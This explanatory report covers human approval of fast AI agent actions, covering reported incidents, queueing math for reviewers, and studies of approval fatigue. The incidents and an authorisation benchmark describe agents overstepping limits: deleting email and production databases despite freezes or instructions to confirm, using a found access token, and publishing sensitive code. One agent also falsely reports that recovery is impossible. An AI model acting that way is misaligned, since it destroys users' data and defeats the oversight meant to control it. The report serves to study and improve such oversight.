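# Human approval of fast AI agent actions: batching, rate limits, staged approval and undo

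## How a fast agent outruns a request for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers with text and leaves the next step to the reader, an agent can itself search folders, run commands, delete files, send messages and log in to other services. Each operation that the agent asks a tool to perform is an action. Some actions do damage, so people who deploy agents often add approval requests, which are messages that hold an action until a person, called the reviewer, allows or refuses it.

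A request for approval works if the reviewer has time to read it and the action waits for the answer. Speed threatens both conditions. In an invented example, a company sets an agent to tidy a shared file store full of old drafts and duplicates. The agent takes 1,200 actions an hour, one every three seconds, and a single employee reviews them. Most are harmless moves and renames. A few would delete something the company still needs, and nothing identifies those in advance.

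The employee can refuse an action before it happens, watch the run and press stop, or read the log afterwards and undo the damage. Some actions are irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo their effects without unacceptable expense or effort, and for these the employee can only use the log to find out what the company has lost. Watching the run also leaves the employee behind the agent. If the employee checks the log once a minute, each check shows twenty new actions that the agent has already taken.

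Under management by consent, the machine acts only after a person agrees, while under management by exception it acts unless a person objects. Requiring consent slows the file-store agent to the employee's reading speed. Management by exception lets the agent run at full speed, but it treats silence as agreement even when the employee is away. The employee also has to object while it can still change the outcome, and a fast agent may leave only a few seconds for that, or no time at all.

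### Four incidents

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, told an agent named OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her email. The agent bulk-deleted hundreds of messages anyway, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her post about it: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. In a screenshot in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, Yue tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on that machine.

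Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The set-up had worked on a toy inbox, but the real one was too large for the same precautions. The likely mechanism is compaction. When the text a model is working from grows too long, the agent's software replaces older parts with a summary, which can leave out a rule. All of this rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots. Yue had little to gain from the embarrassment, but the compaction explanation is a diagnosis made after the fact.

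PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, lost its live database on April 24, 2026. Aquino (2026) interviewed the founder, Jeremy Crane, and describes what happened in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*. A coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, a copy of the system used to test changes safely. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. To do this, it needed an access token, a digital key that lets one program command another. It found one in an unrelated file, and that token permitted every action, including deletion. The volume it targeted had the same name in staging and in the live system.

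In nine seconds, a single call to Railway deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. Crane's project configuration contained explicit safety rules, but Railway's interface, by Crane's account, had no confirmation step. Thirty hours later, Crane was still working to restore service. Railway told Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) that it had restored the data and that it keeps both user backups and disaster backups. The loss was therefore less final than Crane's first posts suggested, but customers had meanwhile arrived for rental cars that nobody could find in the records.

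The Replit case is older and the most firmly confirmed. Fortune reported that in July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit under a "code and action freeze", a declared ban on changes to live systems. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin documented the deletion in a series of posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible". Lemkin recovered the data by hand.

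The fourth case deserves more caution. In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to the developer's reconstruction, given in Antipov (2026), *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the task was to refresh a mirror, a copy of the project used for testing. An existing script could not refresh it in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead somewhere else on the disk. The script followed them into the live project and emptied it.

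The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, of which 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. According to the developer, the rest were live files, and the damage extended to the local version history. The developer had no current remote copy. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the instructions had included leaving the original working environment alone. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss, and the Reddit post has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* notes. Several outlets carried the story, but their reports all trace back to that one post, so the figures rest on one person's account, even though the mechanism is entirely plausible.

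Each of these agents also produced a message admitting fault, and those messages did a lot to make the stories famous. They are poor evidence of what went wrong because, as Live Science points out, a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and from the conversation. The text can be very wrong. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin that restoring the database would not work, but he then restored it.

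### Four causes

These cases differ in how the human lost the chance to intervene, and they need different fixes, so "the AI ignored the human" is too broad a description.

The most obvious cause is the lack of an enforced gate, meaning software that keeps an action from running until approval arrives. PocketOS had written rules, but its provider executed a deletion on request. Lemkin had a freeze that the database did not enforce. Yue had a sentence in a prompt. In each case, a person believed a barrier was in place, but it consisted only of instructions. A more attentive reviewer would not have helped, because no request for approval ever reached one.

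Sometimes the chance to intervene comes too late. Yue noticed the deletions as they happened and objected, which is how management by exception should work, but the objections had no effect until Yue reached the computer. Claude Code did alert its user, writing "Craig, stop and read this. I broke something" (translated from Antipov's account), but the script had already finished.

The reviewer may also be unable to keep up. Crane told Aquino that the deletion happened as he watched from his computer; the first sign of trouble was a run of text messages about systems going down. The file-store agent takes three actions in nine seconds. In the more extreme Claude Code case, the script removed about 468 live files a second, if the developer's figures are right. The agent only had to ask for the script to run, which counted as one action, so a tally of actions would have shown almost no activity.

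But none of the four people faced the most common version of this problem, a queue of approval requests that grows faster than anyone can read it. Users whose agents do ask for approval complain about this. In *Cursor wiped ~300GB from my system after a simple cache cleanup request*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, one commenter objects that with the product's list of pre-approved commands "almost everything requires manual confirmation". The same thread discusses a setting named "Run Everything". A reviewer who cannot keep up can easily switch the requests off, which leaves no approval step at all.

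The last cause is a reviewer who approves without judging. One reason is approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate. It lowers the catch rate, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops. But a fresh and careful reviewer can also approve blindly if the request leaves out what matters. *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, another thread on the Cursor forum, describes an agent that reported an issue and offered to implement a fix. The user agreed, and the agent wiped about 128 GB, including nearly everything on the desktop. According to Cursor's explanation, which the user pasted into the thread, the deletion command was badly quoted and its file path broke apart.

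The details come from one user and from a model's account of itself, so they may be wrong. Still, agreeing to "a fix" is different from agreeing to a command that permanently deletes folders. To judge the command, the user would have needed to see it and know enough about Windows quoting rules to spot the mistake.

These causes can also combine. If Railway's interface had required confirmation, someone at PocketOS might have had to decide whether a volume with an ambiguous name belonged to staging, and might well have decided that it did.

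### An instruction to ask and a gate that holds

Telling an agent to "ask me first" often fails as a safeguard because of how agents work. At each step, a language model receives text containing the user's request, any standing rules and the results of earlier actions. It produces more text, which may include a call to a tool, such as a command to delete a folder. A surrounding program, often called the harness, reads the call and runs it.

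An instruction to ask for approval before deleting something is part of the model's input. It makes the model more likely to ask and less likely to delete too early, but the rest of the input, including the goal of finishing the job, can outweigh it. The instruction can also drop out of the input altogether. If the model issues the deletion anyway, no later step checks whether it asked first.

A gate checks the model's calls in the harness or in the tool itself. It lets a deletion call run only if it finds a recorded approval, no matter how many times the model repeats the call. For the file store, the instruction would be a line in the prompt telling the agent to ask before deleting anything, while the gate would be an account without permission to delete, plus a service that deletes only what the employee has approved.

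The same difference applies to stopping an agent. A "stop" typed into a chat is more text for the model. Killing the process ends the program that runs the calls, which is why it worked for Yue when the messages had not. Replit also responded with changes to its system rather than a more strongly worded instruction to freeze. Masad announced an automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

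Four anecdotes cannot show how often words alone fail, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something close to that in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their users' authorisation and expanded them into 286 tasks across ten domains, including travel and healthcare. Each task had an instruction, completion criteria and a list of specific actions the user had not authorised. In one task, the agent was allowed to consult a programming forum about an error but not to post there. In the test run, it published sensitive code on the forum under the user's account, then reported the correct fix.

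The researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible in their test environment. The agent always had an authorised way to finish the job, and a simulated user replied only when the agent made contact. They ran four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Z.ai's GLM 5.3) at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

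Higher reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate of unauthorised actions (19.1% against 19.3%). Of the runs that completed the task, 19.1% contained an unauthorised action, which a user who checked only the result would have missed. In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped more under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or a tempting shortcut (23.5%), than under malicious instructions planted in the environment (17.6%).

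Runs in which the agent consulted the user before completing the task had a lower rate of overstepping, 14.0% against 21.6%. Zhang and colleagues advise against a causal reading until there are studies with real people, and their simulated user was an unusually good reviewer: it was always reachable, never tired, and instructed to refuse every listed violation put to it. Even with this reviewer, agents overstepped in one in seven of the runs in which they consulted it.

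When agents choose when to consult the user, they often do so too late to prevent the first unauthorised action. In 313 runs, the agent both took an unauthorised action and consulted the user at some point. In 214 of these (68%), every consultation came after the first unauthorised action.

The researchers built the tasks from known failures and put pressure on the agent in each one, so the 19.2% does not measure how often everyday agent jobs go wrong. It may also be an undercount, since only violations on the prepared list register. The test differs from the four incidents because the researchers kept the boundary out of the material the agent saw. The agent had to infer from an ordinary request what it was not supposed to do, whereas Yue and Lemkin had stated their limits outright. Agents may follow an explicit "do not act without approval" more reliably than an implied one, but the researchers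 did not measure the difference. The results do show that, when nothing enforces the user's limits, current models cross them often enough that nobody should rely on a prompt to protect data they must not lose.

An approval gate controls only the route it is placed on. If Crane's coding tool had required confirmation before running its built-in delete function, the agent could still have reached Railway with the token it found. A gate at Railway's end, on the command that deletes a volume, would have applied to any caller with that token.

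At an approval gate, the person also answers only the question that the gate's designer chose. If the clean-up script in the Claude Code case had needed approval, the developer would have been asked, once, for permission to run a script that clears out an old test copy. Most developers would have said yes. A refusal would have been at all likely only if the request had mentioned the 614 links into the live project, and the agent that wrote the script had apparently not taken them into account.

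## How many decisions one person can review

A gate can hold every dangerous action and still fail if nobody has time to answer its requests. Whether one person can keep up depends partly on how many requests arrive and how long each takes to review. The invented file-store agent takes 1,200 actions an hour. Of these, 900 are reads, such as opening a file or listing a folder. Another 240 are edits, mostly moves or renames, to files whose earlier versions the store keeps. The remaining 60 are deletions, of which 48 send a file to a recycle bin and 12 remove it permanently. The employee takes 30 seconds to review a request, enough to look at the file and decide.

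The arrival rate is the number of approval requests that reach the reviewer per hour. The review rate is the number the reviewer can decide per hour, here 120. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by the review rate, or the share of the reviewer's time that the requests would fill. The company cannot easily change how fast its employee reads, but it decides which actions need approval, and that choice changes utilisation by a factor of a hundred.

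| Actions that need approval | Requests an hour | Utilisation | Fewest reviewers who could keep up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 1,200 | 10 | 11 |
| All changes (edits and deletions) | 300 | 2.5 | 3 |
| All deletions | 60 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Permanent deletions only | 12 | 0.1 | 1 |

When utilisation is above 1, the effect depends on what the agent does while it waits for approval. Suppose every change needs approval and the agent keeps working on other files. Each hour 300 requests arrive and the employee clears 120, so the backlog grows by 180. After an eight-hour day, 1,440 requests are waiting, which would take another twelve hours to read. The queue and the average wait keep growing for as long as the agent runs.

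If the agent instead waits for an answer to each request before continuing, no queue forms, because only one request is open at a time, but the work takes longer. An hour of tidying takes three and a half hours, including two and a half hours of review. If every action needs approval, it takes eleven hours.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed that load, the system should slow down, pause its less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Without such a rule, the reviewer will probably read less without saying so.

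### Waits just below the limit

A utilisation below 1 means that the reviewer can keep up on average, but the answers may still be slow. The simplest standard model of a queue, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *M/M/1 Queue* sets out, gives this formula:

mean time to a decision = 1 / (review rate − arrival rate)

The mean time to a decision includes both the wait and the review itself. If a reviewer can handle 120 requests an hour and 60 arrive, it is 1/(120 − 60) of an hour, or one minute, and half of that is waiting. If 108 arrive, it is 1/(120 − 108) of an hour, or five minutes, of which four and a half are waiting. The number of requests has risen by 80%, but the wait is nine times as long. At 119 requests an hour, the mean time to a decision is an hour.

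This happens because requests arrive unevenly. Sometimes the employee has nothing to review and cannot save that time for later. When several requests then arrive together, the employee needs spare capacity to clear them. At 60 requests an hour, the employee can review 60 more, so a backlog of twelve clears in about twelve minutes. At 108 requests an hour, the employee can review only twelve more, so the same backlog lasts an hour, and another cluster has probably arrived by then. At a utilisation of exactly 1 there is no spare capacity, which is why ten reviewers would not be enough to approve every action.

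The formula assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive randomly and independently, and a queue with no size limit. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones, and that the process runs long enough for the averages to settle.

Agents are likely to send requests in bursts, which violates the assumption about arrivals. A clean-up agent may spend most of an hour comparing copies and then ask to delete sixty files at once. Utilisation over the hour is still 0.5, but the last request waits half an hour, and the average time from request to decision is about 15 minutes instead of one.

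Review times matter too. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat human review of AI output as a queue and use a formula that works for any pattern of review times:

mean wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × mean review time

Here ρ is utilisation, and c is the standard deviation of the review times divided by their mean. For the exponential pattern c equals 1, and the result is the same as the simpler formula gives. Suppose instead that nineteen requests in twenty take the employee 15 seconds, while the twentieth takes five and a quarter minutes because the employee has to ask the file's owner. The mean is still 30 seconds, so a company that records only its average review time will see no difference. But at 108 requests an hour the mean wait rises from four and a half minutes to about thirteen, because many easy requests are waiting behind a hard one.

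Even if the mean wait is accurate, some requests take much longer. At 108 requests an hour, under the simple model, about one in seven would still be open after ten minutes if the employee takes them in order. In a worked example from *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules on agents while they run, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits for a manager, and the system refuses it if nobody answers within ten minutes. Besanson argues that sending an action to a person is too slow to count as oversight once the expected wait exceeds the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no reviewer is free in time, the system should refuse the action, because allowing it would remove the approval step under heavy load.

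Besanson's version of the formula also covers several reviewers who share one queue. With a second employee, the average wait at 108 requests an hour drops from four and a half minutes to about 8 seconds. Each reviewer is then busy 45% of the time, so one is usually free when a request comes in. Getting answers this quickly means paying two people who are idle more than half the time.

### What counts as capacity

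The figure of 120 reviews an hour is optimistic because it assumes that the employee does nothing else and never pauses. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. If the same limit holds for approvals, the employee should get no more than 84 requests an hour. If the employee has another job and can spare only a quarter of each hour, capacity falls to 30. Reviewing all 60 deletions would then take twice the time available (a utilisation of 2), so the employee could review only the permanent ones, at a utilisation of 0.4.

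A long queue can also shorten review time. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it gives the reviewer a reason to check fewer items and spend less time on each, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. This result is derived mathematically for a reviewer who wants to save time, not observed in real people. Real reviewers may also catch a smaller share of problems as volume rises for other reasons.

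Either way, it can make the calculation misleading. An employee who spends only 10 seconds on each request can handle 360 an hour, so approving all 300 changes now seems to give a utilisation of 0.83. The queue is stable and the dashboard shows no problem, but the employee may no longer be opening the files. The review time in the formula should therefore be the time a sound decision takes, measured when the reviewer is not in a hurry.

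Skimming may not save time. Bartolucci and Vivo count repairing missed errors as part of the reviewer's workload. For the 60 deletions an hour, cutting each review from 30 seconds to 10 saves 20 minutes, but missing one more wrong deletion would cancel that saving if the data took half an hour to restore.

A company also can't tell from an agent's accuracy alone how many reviews it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a method called READY, which measures how much human review a system needs to reach a given reliability. Two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same 76% target. As an illustration, applying those shares to the 300 changes in the file store would give a utilisation of 0.98 for the first system and 0.74 for the second. The mean time to a decision would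 be 25 minutes for the first and about two minutes for the second.

### One person and several agents

The company might have one employee oversee several tidying agents, each working in its own part of the store. Robotics researchers worked on this problem long before language models could use tools. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can operate at once.

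Their estimate needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the person spends on the robot at each turn (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", since much of it is thinking that nobody can time directly). One full cycle is the sum of the two, so a robot takes up the fraction interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time) of the person's attention. Dividing the person's whole attention by that fraction gives the number of robots:

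fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

For approval requests, neglect time is how long an agent works before it must stop and ask. If all deletions need approval, each file-store agent works for about a minute before asking, and fan-out is 60/30 + 1 = 3. If only permanent deletions need approval, each agent works for about five minutes and fan-out is 11. If every change needs approval, each agent works for 12 seconds and fan-out is 1.4, so the employee cannot keep even two agents busy.

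These figures are upper limits. One employee can handle three agents only if their requests arrive in perfect rotation and the employee never pauses, which is a utilisation of 1. Olsen and Goodrich say that real fan-out is lower than the formula predicts. Sometimes the task has no use for more robots. More often the limit is the person, who has to remember what each robot is doing and whose interaction time grows with the number of robots.

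*Fan-out*, a 2004 paper by Olsen and Wood that tested the idea on simulated robots, suggests why interaction time grows as robots are added. It divides that time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling its situation, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two steps take almost no time with one robot and get longer with each one added. For the file store, the 30-second review was timed with one agent, so it may take longer with five.

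Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting for its operator:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Part of the waiting time is ordinary queueing, while the operator deals with another vehicle. The rest is time when a vehicle needs help but the operator has not noticed, which the researchers call loss of situation awareness. To measure both, they had 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13. The four versions of the software ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

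Operators took 81.5 seconds on average to deal with a drone once they had turned to it. A drone queued behind another one waited 35 seconds, but when an operator had failed to notice a problem, the average delay was 263.7 seconds. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the waiting times from the harder sessions into the formula, predicted capacity fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

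The 36% figure is for the version that fired unless a person vetoed it, which is called management by exception. That version took over much of the routine work, but human limits remained because someone still had to notice when a route or a plan needed changing. Another version pointed out busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. It backfired because people became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

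Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against applying them to other settings. Employees are also notified of approval requests, whereas a drone operator may get no alert when a drone is heading for danger. Still, the formula shows that a short delay in noticing requests can greatly reduce fan-out. If the employee takes two minutes to notice each request from the agents that ask only about permanent deletions, fan-out falls from 11 to 300/(30 + 120) + 1 = 3.

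Fan-out also depends on how well the person judges the agent. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into the time a robot can manage alone and the time the human believes it can. In the study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. The robot's ability sets the upper limit, and actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the human's estimate of the robot's ability becomes less accurate. If an employee checks every minute on agents that could safely run for five, the employee can supervise only as many as if each could run for one minute.

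### Coding agents in parallel

Most of the recent evidence comes from software developers, who now often run several coding agents side by side. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) writes that he was sceptical at first. He had to review whatever the agents wrote, so he thought his reading speed would limit the work and a second agent would only put him further behind. He began running agents in parallel anyway.

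Most people seem to run few agents at once. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found in 30 days of Claude Code usage data that 84% of users never ran more than two agents at the same time. Another 11.4% peaked at three, and 4.7% reached four or more. These figures may reflect habit more than human limits, and Jellyfish suggests that the average user is still early in the learning curve.

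Many systems also let their agents run only briefly without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The file-store agent takes 30 seconds to run ten steps, the same time as a single review, so its fan-out would be 2.

Some developers use agents to monitor other agents. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) assigned agents to spot when another had become "hung or stuck in place". Another developer built a relay that passes messages between two coding agents, and it freezes and alerts him or her if anything odd happens. These arrangements can help a person notice a problem sooner, but the person still has to understand it and decide what to do.

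Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, tested how far better tools can help. The team, from Microsoft Research and Columbia University, first interviewed 14 developers who had experience with parallel agents. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once. Errors and requests for clarification needed an immediate response, but the developers missed these signals most often, so an agent might sit idle until someone checked. Cummings and Mitchell measured the same unnoticed waiting, which occurred here even though the agents had asked for help.

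The researchers then built ParallelPilot, which plans how to divide the work, logs each session and shows on one dashboard which agents need attention. Sixteen developers each had 20 minutes for each of two small six-task projects, one with the tool and one without. With the tool, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers finished 63% more tasks per minute. Their rating of how well they noticed when an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.63 to 6.19 on a seven-point scale.

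Participants' sense of control rose only slightly, from 3.94 to 4.31, as did their rating of how well their interventions redirected the agents, from 3.94 to 4.13. Neither change was statistically significant, though a study of 16 people could easily have missed a modest improvement. The tasks did not require anyone to review the code, so the gain in speed shows how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be more than the number whose work that person can check. In terms of fan-out, the dashboard seems to have cut waiting time without making judgement quicker. One participant noticed a tendency to "just keep going forward" with the tool, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting the agents' work less deeply.

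## How well people review when requests are many

The queueing formulas count a request as handled once the employee answers it, right or wrong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment on how often people answer correctly. The company published it in August 2026, when it was about to replace most approval requests in its coding agent with an automated check.

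Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment with an agent that asked for permission before running commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

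The testers refused the dangerous command in 13.6% of cases (143 of 1,053), while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% early in a session, and those who had already answered 50 or more requests refused about 5%.

With so many testers, chance alone would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. It is harder to say how far the result applies to people doing their own work. A developer who sees a command that would erase a month of work has a strong reason to stop, while the testers had no project of their own to lose. Some may also have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Having nothing to lose probably matters more, so real users would probably do better than 13.6%, but nobody knows by how much.

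The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random. People who click quickly get through more requests, so they may be overrepresented among those who had answered 50 or more. If so, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than the effect of answering many requests. The overall rate is much closer to 17% than to 5%, which suggests that most testers saw the command early and that the 5% figure comes from a minority.

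Anthropic also sells the product that the comparison favours, and it reported the study when announcing that product. An independent replication would therefore be useful, though older research with pilots and baggage screeners is consistent with the result.

Even if the whole decline is real, it explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who had barely started let through about 83% of the dangerous commands, so approval fatigue can account for at most the additional 12 percentage points.

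### Approval rates and bypassed prompts

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. That makes the high approval rate much weaker evidence of reflexive clicking.

An approval rate doesn't show whether a reviewer catches dangerous requests. If ten of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%. A good but fussy reviewer might refuse the ten dangerous requests and another twenty that seem unnecessary, for an approval rate of 97%. Someone who refuses thirty requests at random also approves 97%, but will usually catch none of the dangerous ones. To tell these last two reviewers apart, the company would have to know which requests were dangerous. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude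 proposes, so they are willing to say no, but people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

Users' efforts to avoid the requests are more telling. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule that approves certain shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node, which are nearly as permissive in practice because a Python program can delete files just as a shell command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. 62% had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

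Some of these users may have good reasons. A developer whose agent runs on a disposable copy of a project loses little by letting it act without approval, and Anthropic's figures do not separate such cases from reckless ones. But real damage has been reported. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of the 290 reports it analyses to automatic approval, and 31 to requests that gave too little information to judge.

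In the file-store case, one rule that allows Python would let the agent delete files through a script without asking. The employee's utilisation would drop and the queue would empty, so the approval system would seem to have improved by every measure in the last section.

People who carefully review one part of an agent's work may still approve other parts with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. A developer can go back and fix bad code before it goes live, but a command that deletes data takes effect at once and may leave no trace in the code the developer reviews later.

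In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents reported approving actions without close review more often than those who did not. Knowing the risks seems unlikely to have made them careless. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more requests. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, because it relies on developers' own descriptions of their habits and its sample was not meant to be representative. Still, the result makes it doubtful that warning people about the danger is enough to change how they answer requests.

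### Careful checks that miss the fault

People can approve something bad for reasons other than inattention. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people each work on six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The participants could read and edit the agent's code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They also had to run supplied checks, which they were told in the instructions covered only basic functions.

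The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at four or five out of five.

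Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases. But in 23 cases the extra checking was too general to help. For instance, they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own work. In one task, the faulty code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the total should have been zero, but testing it with a cancelled charge would not. In five cases participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

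Beginners in Python fixed about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, though part of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Fatigue does not explain these results well. The participants had only six tasks, and they did better in the second half of the session, when they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. Between the halves they saw how their earlier solutions had scored, and several said this made them check more thoroughly. Most of them did not know where the mistake might be.

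Participants seemed to pay more attention after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task that had failed its checks, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive. If the pattern holds, people reviewing a stream of agent actions may miss dangerous requests, which usually follow a long run of harmless ones.

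Watching an agent work is difficult in a different way, because the person has to follow both the agent and what it is acting on. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied this using "dark patterns", web designs that trick people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share personal data. Participants did some tasks themselves. For others, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip ahead to signal disagreement.

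Supervising the agent worked better than browsing alone for ten of the 16 kinds of dark pattern, equally well for four and worse for two. With harmful default settings, for example, people avoided the trap 80% of the time as supervisors and 33% on their own. Supervisors often did so without spotting the trick, because they stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. However, they were stopping a recording, which delayed no real work. An employee who halts the file-store agent at every surprise does delay work, and so will probably halt it less often.

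The supervisors also tended to follow the agent's path and ignore the rest of the page. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Asked whether they had noticed a dark pattern, 66% said no after supervising, compared with 59% after working alone. The screen showed the agent's written plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants said they switched between the two, often missing actions as a result. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

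Even so, when the agent explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, participants almost always examined what it was about to do. Most of Anthropic's testers, by contrast, approved a dangerous command. Tang and colleagues' participants faced few such requests, and each concerned something they could understand, like a purchase. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell whether having few requests or understanding them mattered more.

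### Time pressure and surprising automation

Aviation researchers studied approval steps decades before coding agents existed. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descent scenarios. In each scenario, air traffic control sent instructions, and the pilots had to decide whether to accept the responses that the aircraft's automated systems proposed. Every scenario contained a conflict that a pilot should have caught.

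Some of the conflicts came from instructions whose goals could not all be met, and the rest from sound instructions that the automation would carry out in the wrong way. Pilots often missed both kinds and so accepted actions they should have refused. They did worse under time pressure and had particular trouble with the second kind. They were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected.

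Olson's 2001 review, *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions taken by automation are hard to notice. Pilots look at particular instruments to confirm that what they expected has happened. On some aircraft, choosing a different runway also deletes the altitude limits that the pilot has entered for the descent. A pilot who confirms that the runway has changed may have no reason to look at the altitudes. Time pressure makes this worse, because people in a hurry use less of the available information, examine it less deeply and tend to stick with one strategy.

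The file-store agent could produce both kinds of conflict. If the company told it to remove every duplicate and keep all signed contracts, those goals would conflict as soon as it found two copies of a contract. The agent could also propose a bad method for an acceptable goal, such as deleting an old folder with a command that also followed links into live folders. The employee would confirm that the folder was old and approve the command. The script that emptied a live project in the Claude Code case had this kind of fault.

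The four-drone experiment offers some evidence on whether to let an agent act unless someone objects, because one version fired unless the operator vetoed it. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that this version did best on several measures. Its operators kept the drones waiting for the shortest time and best understood what was going on.

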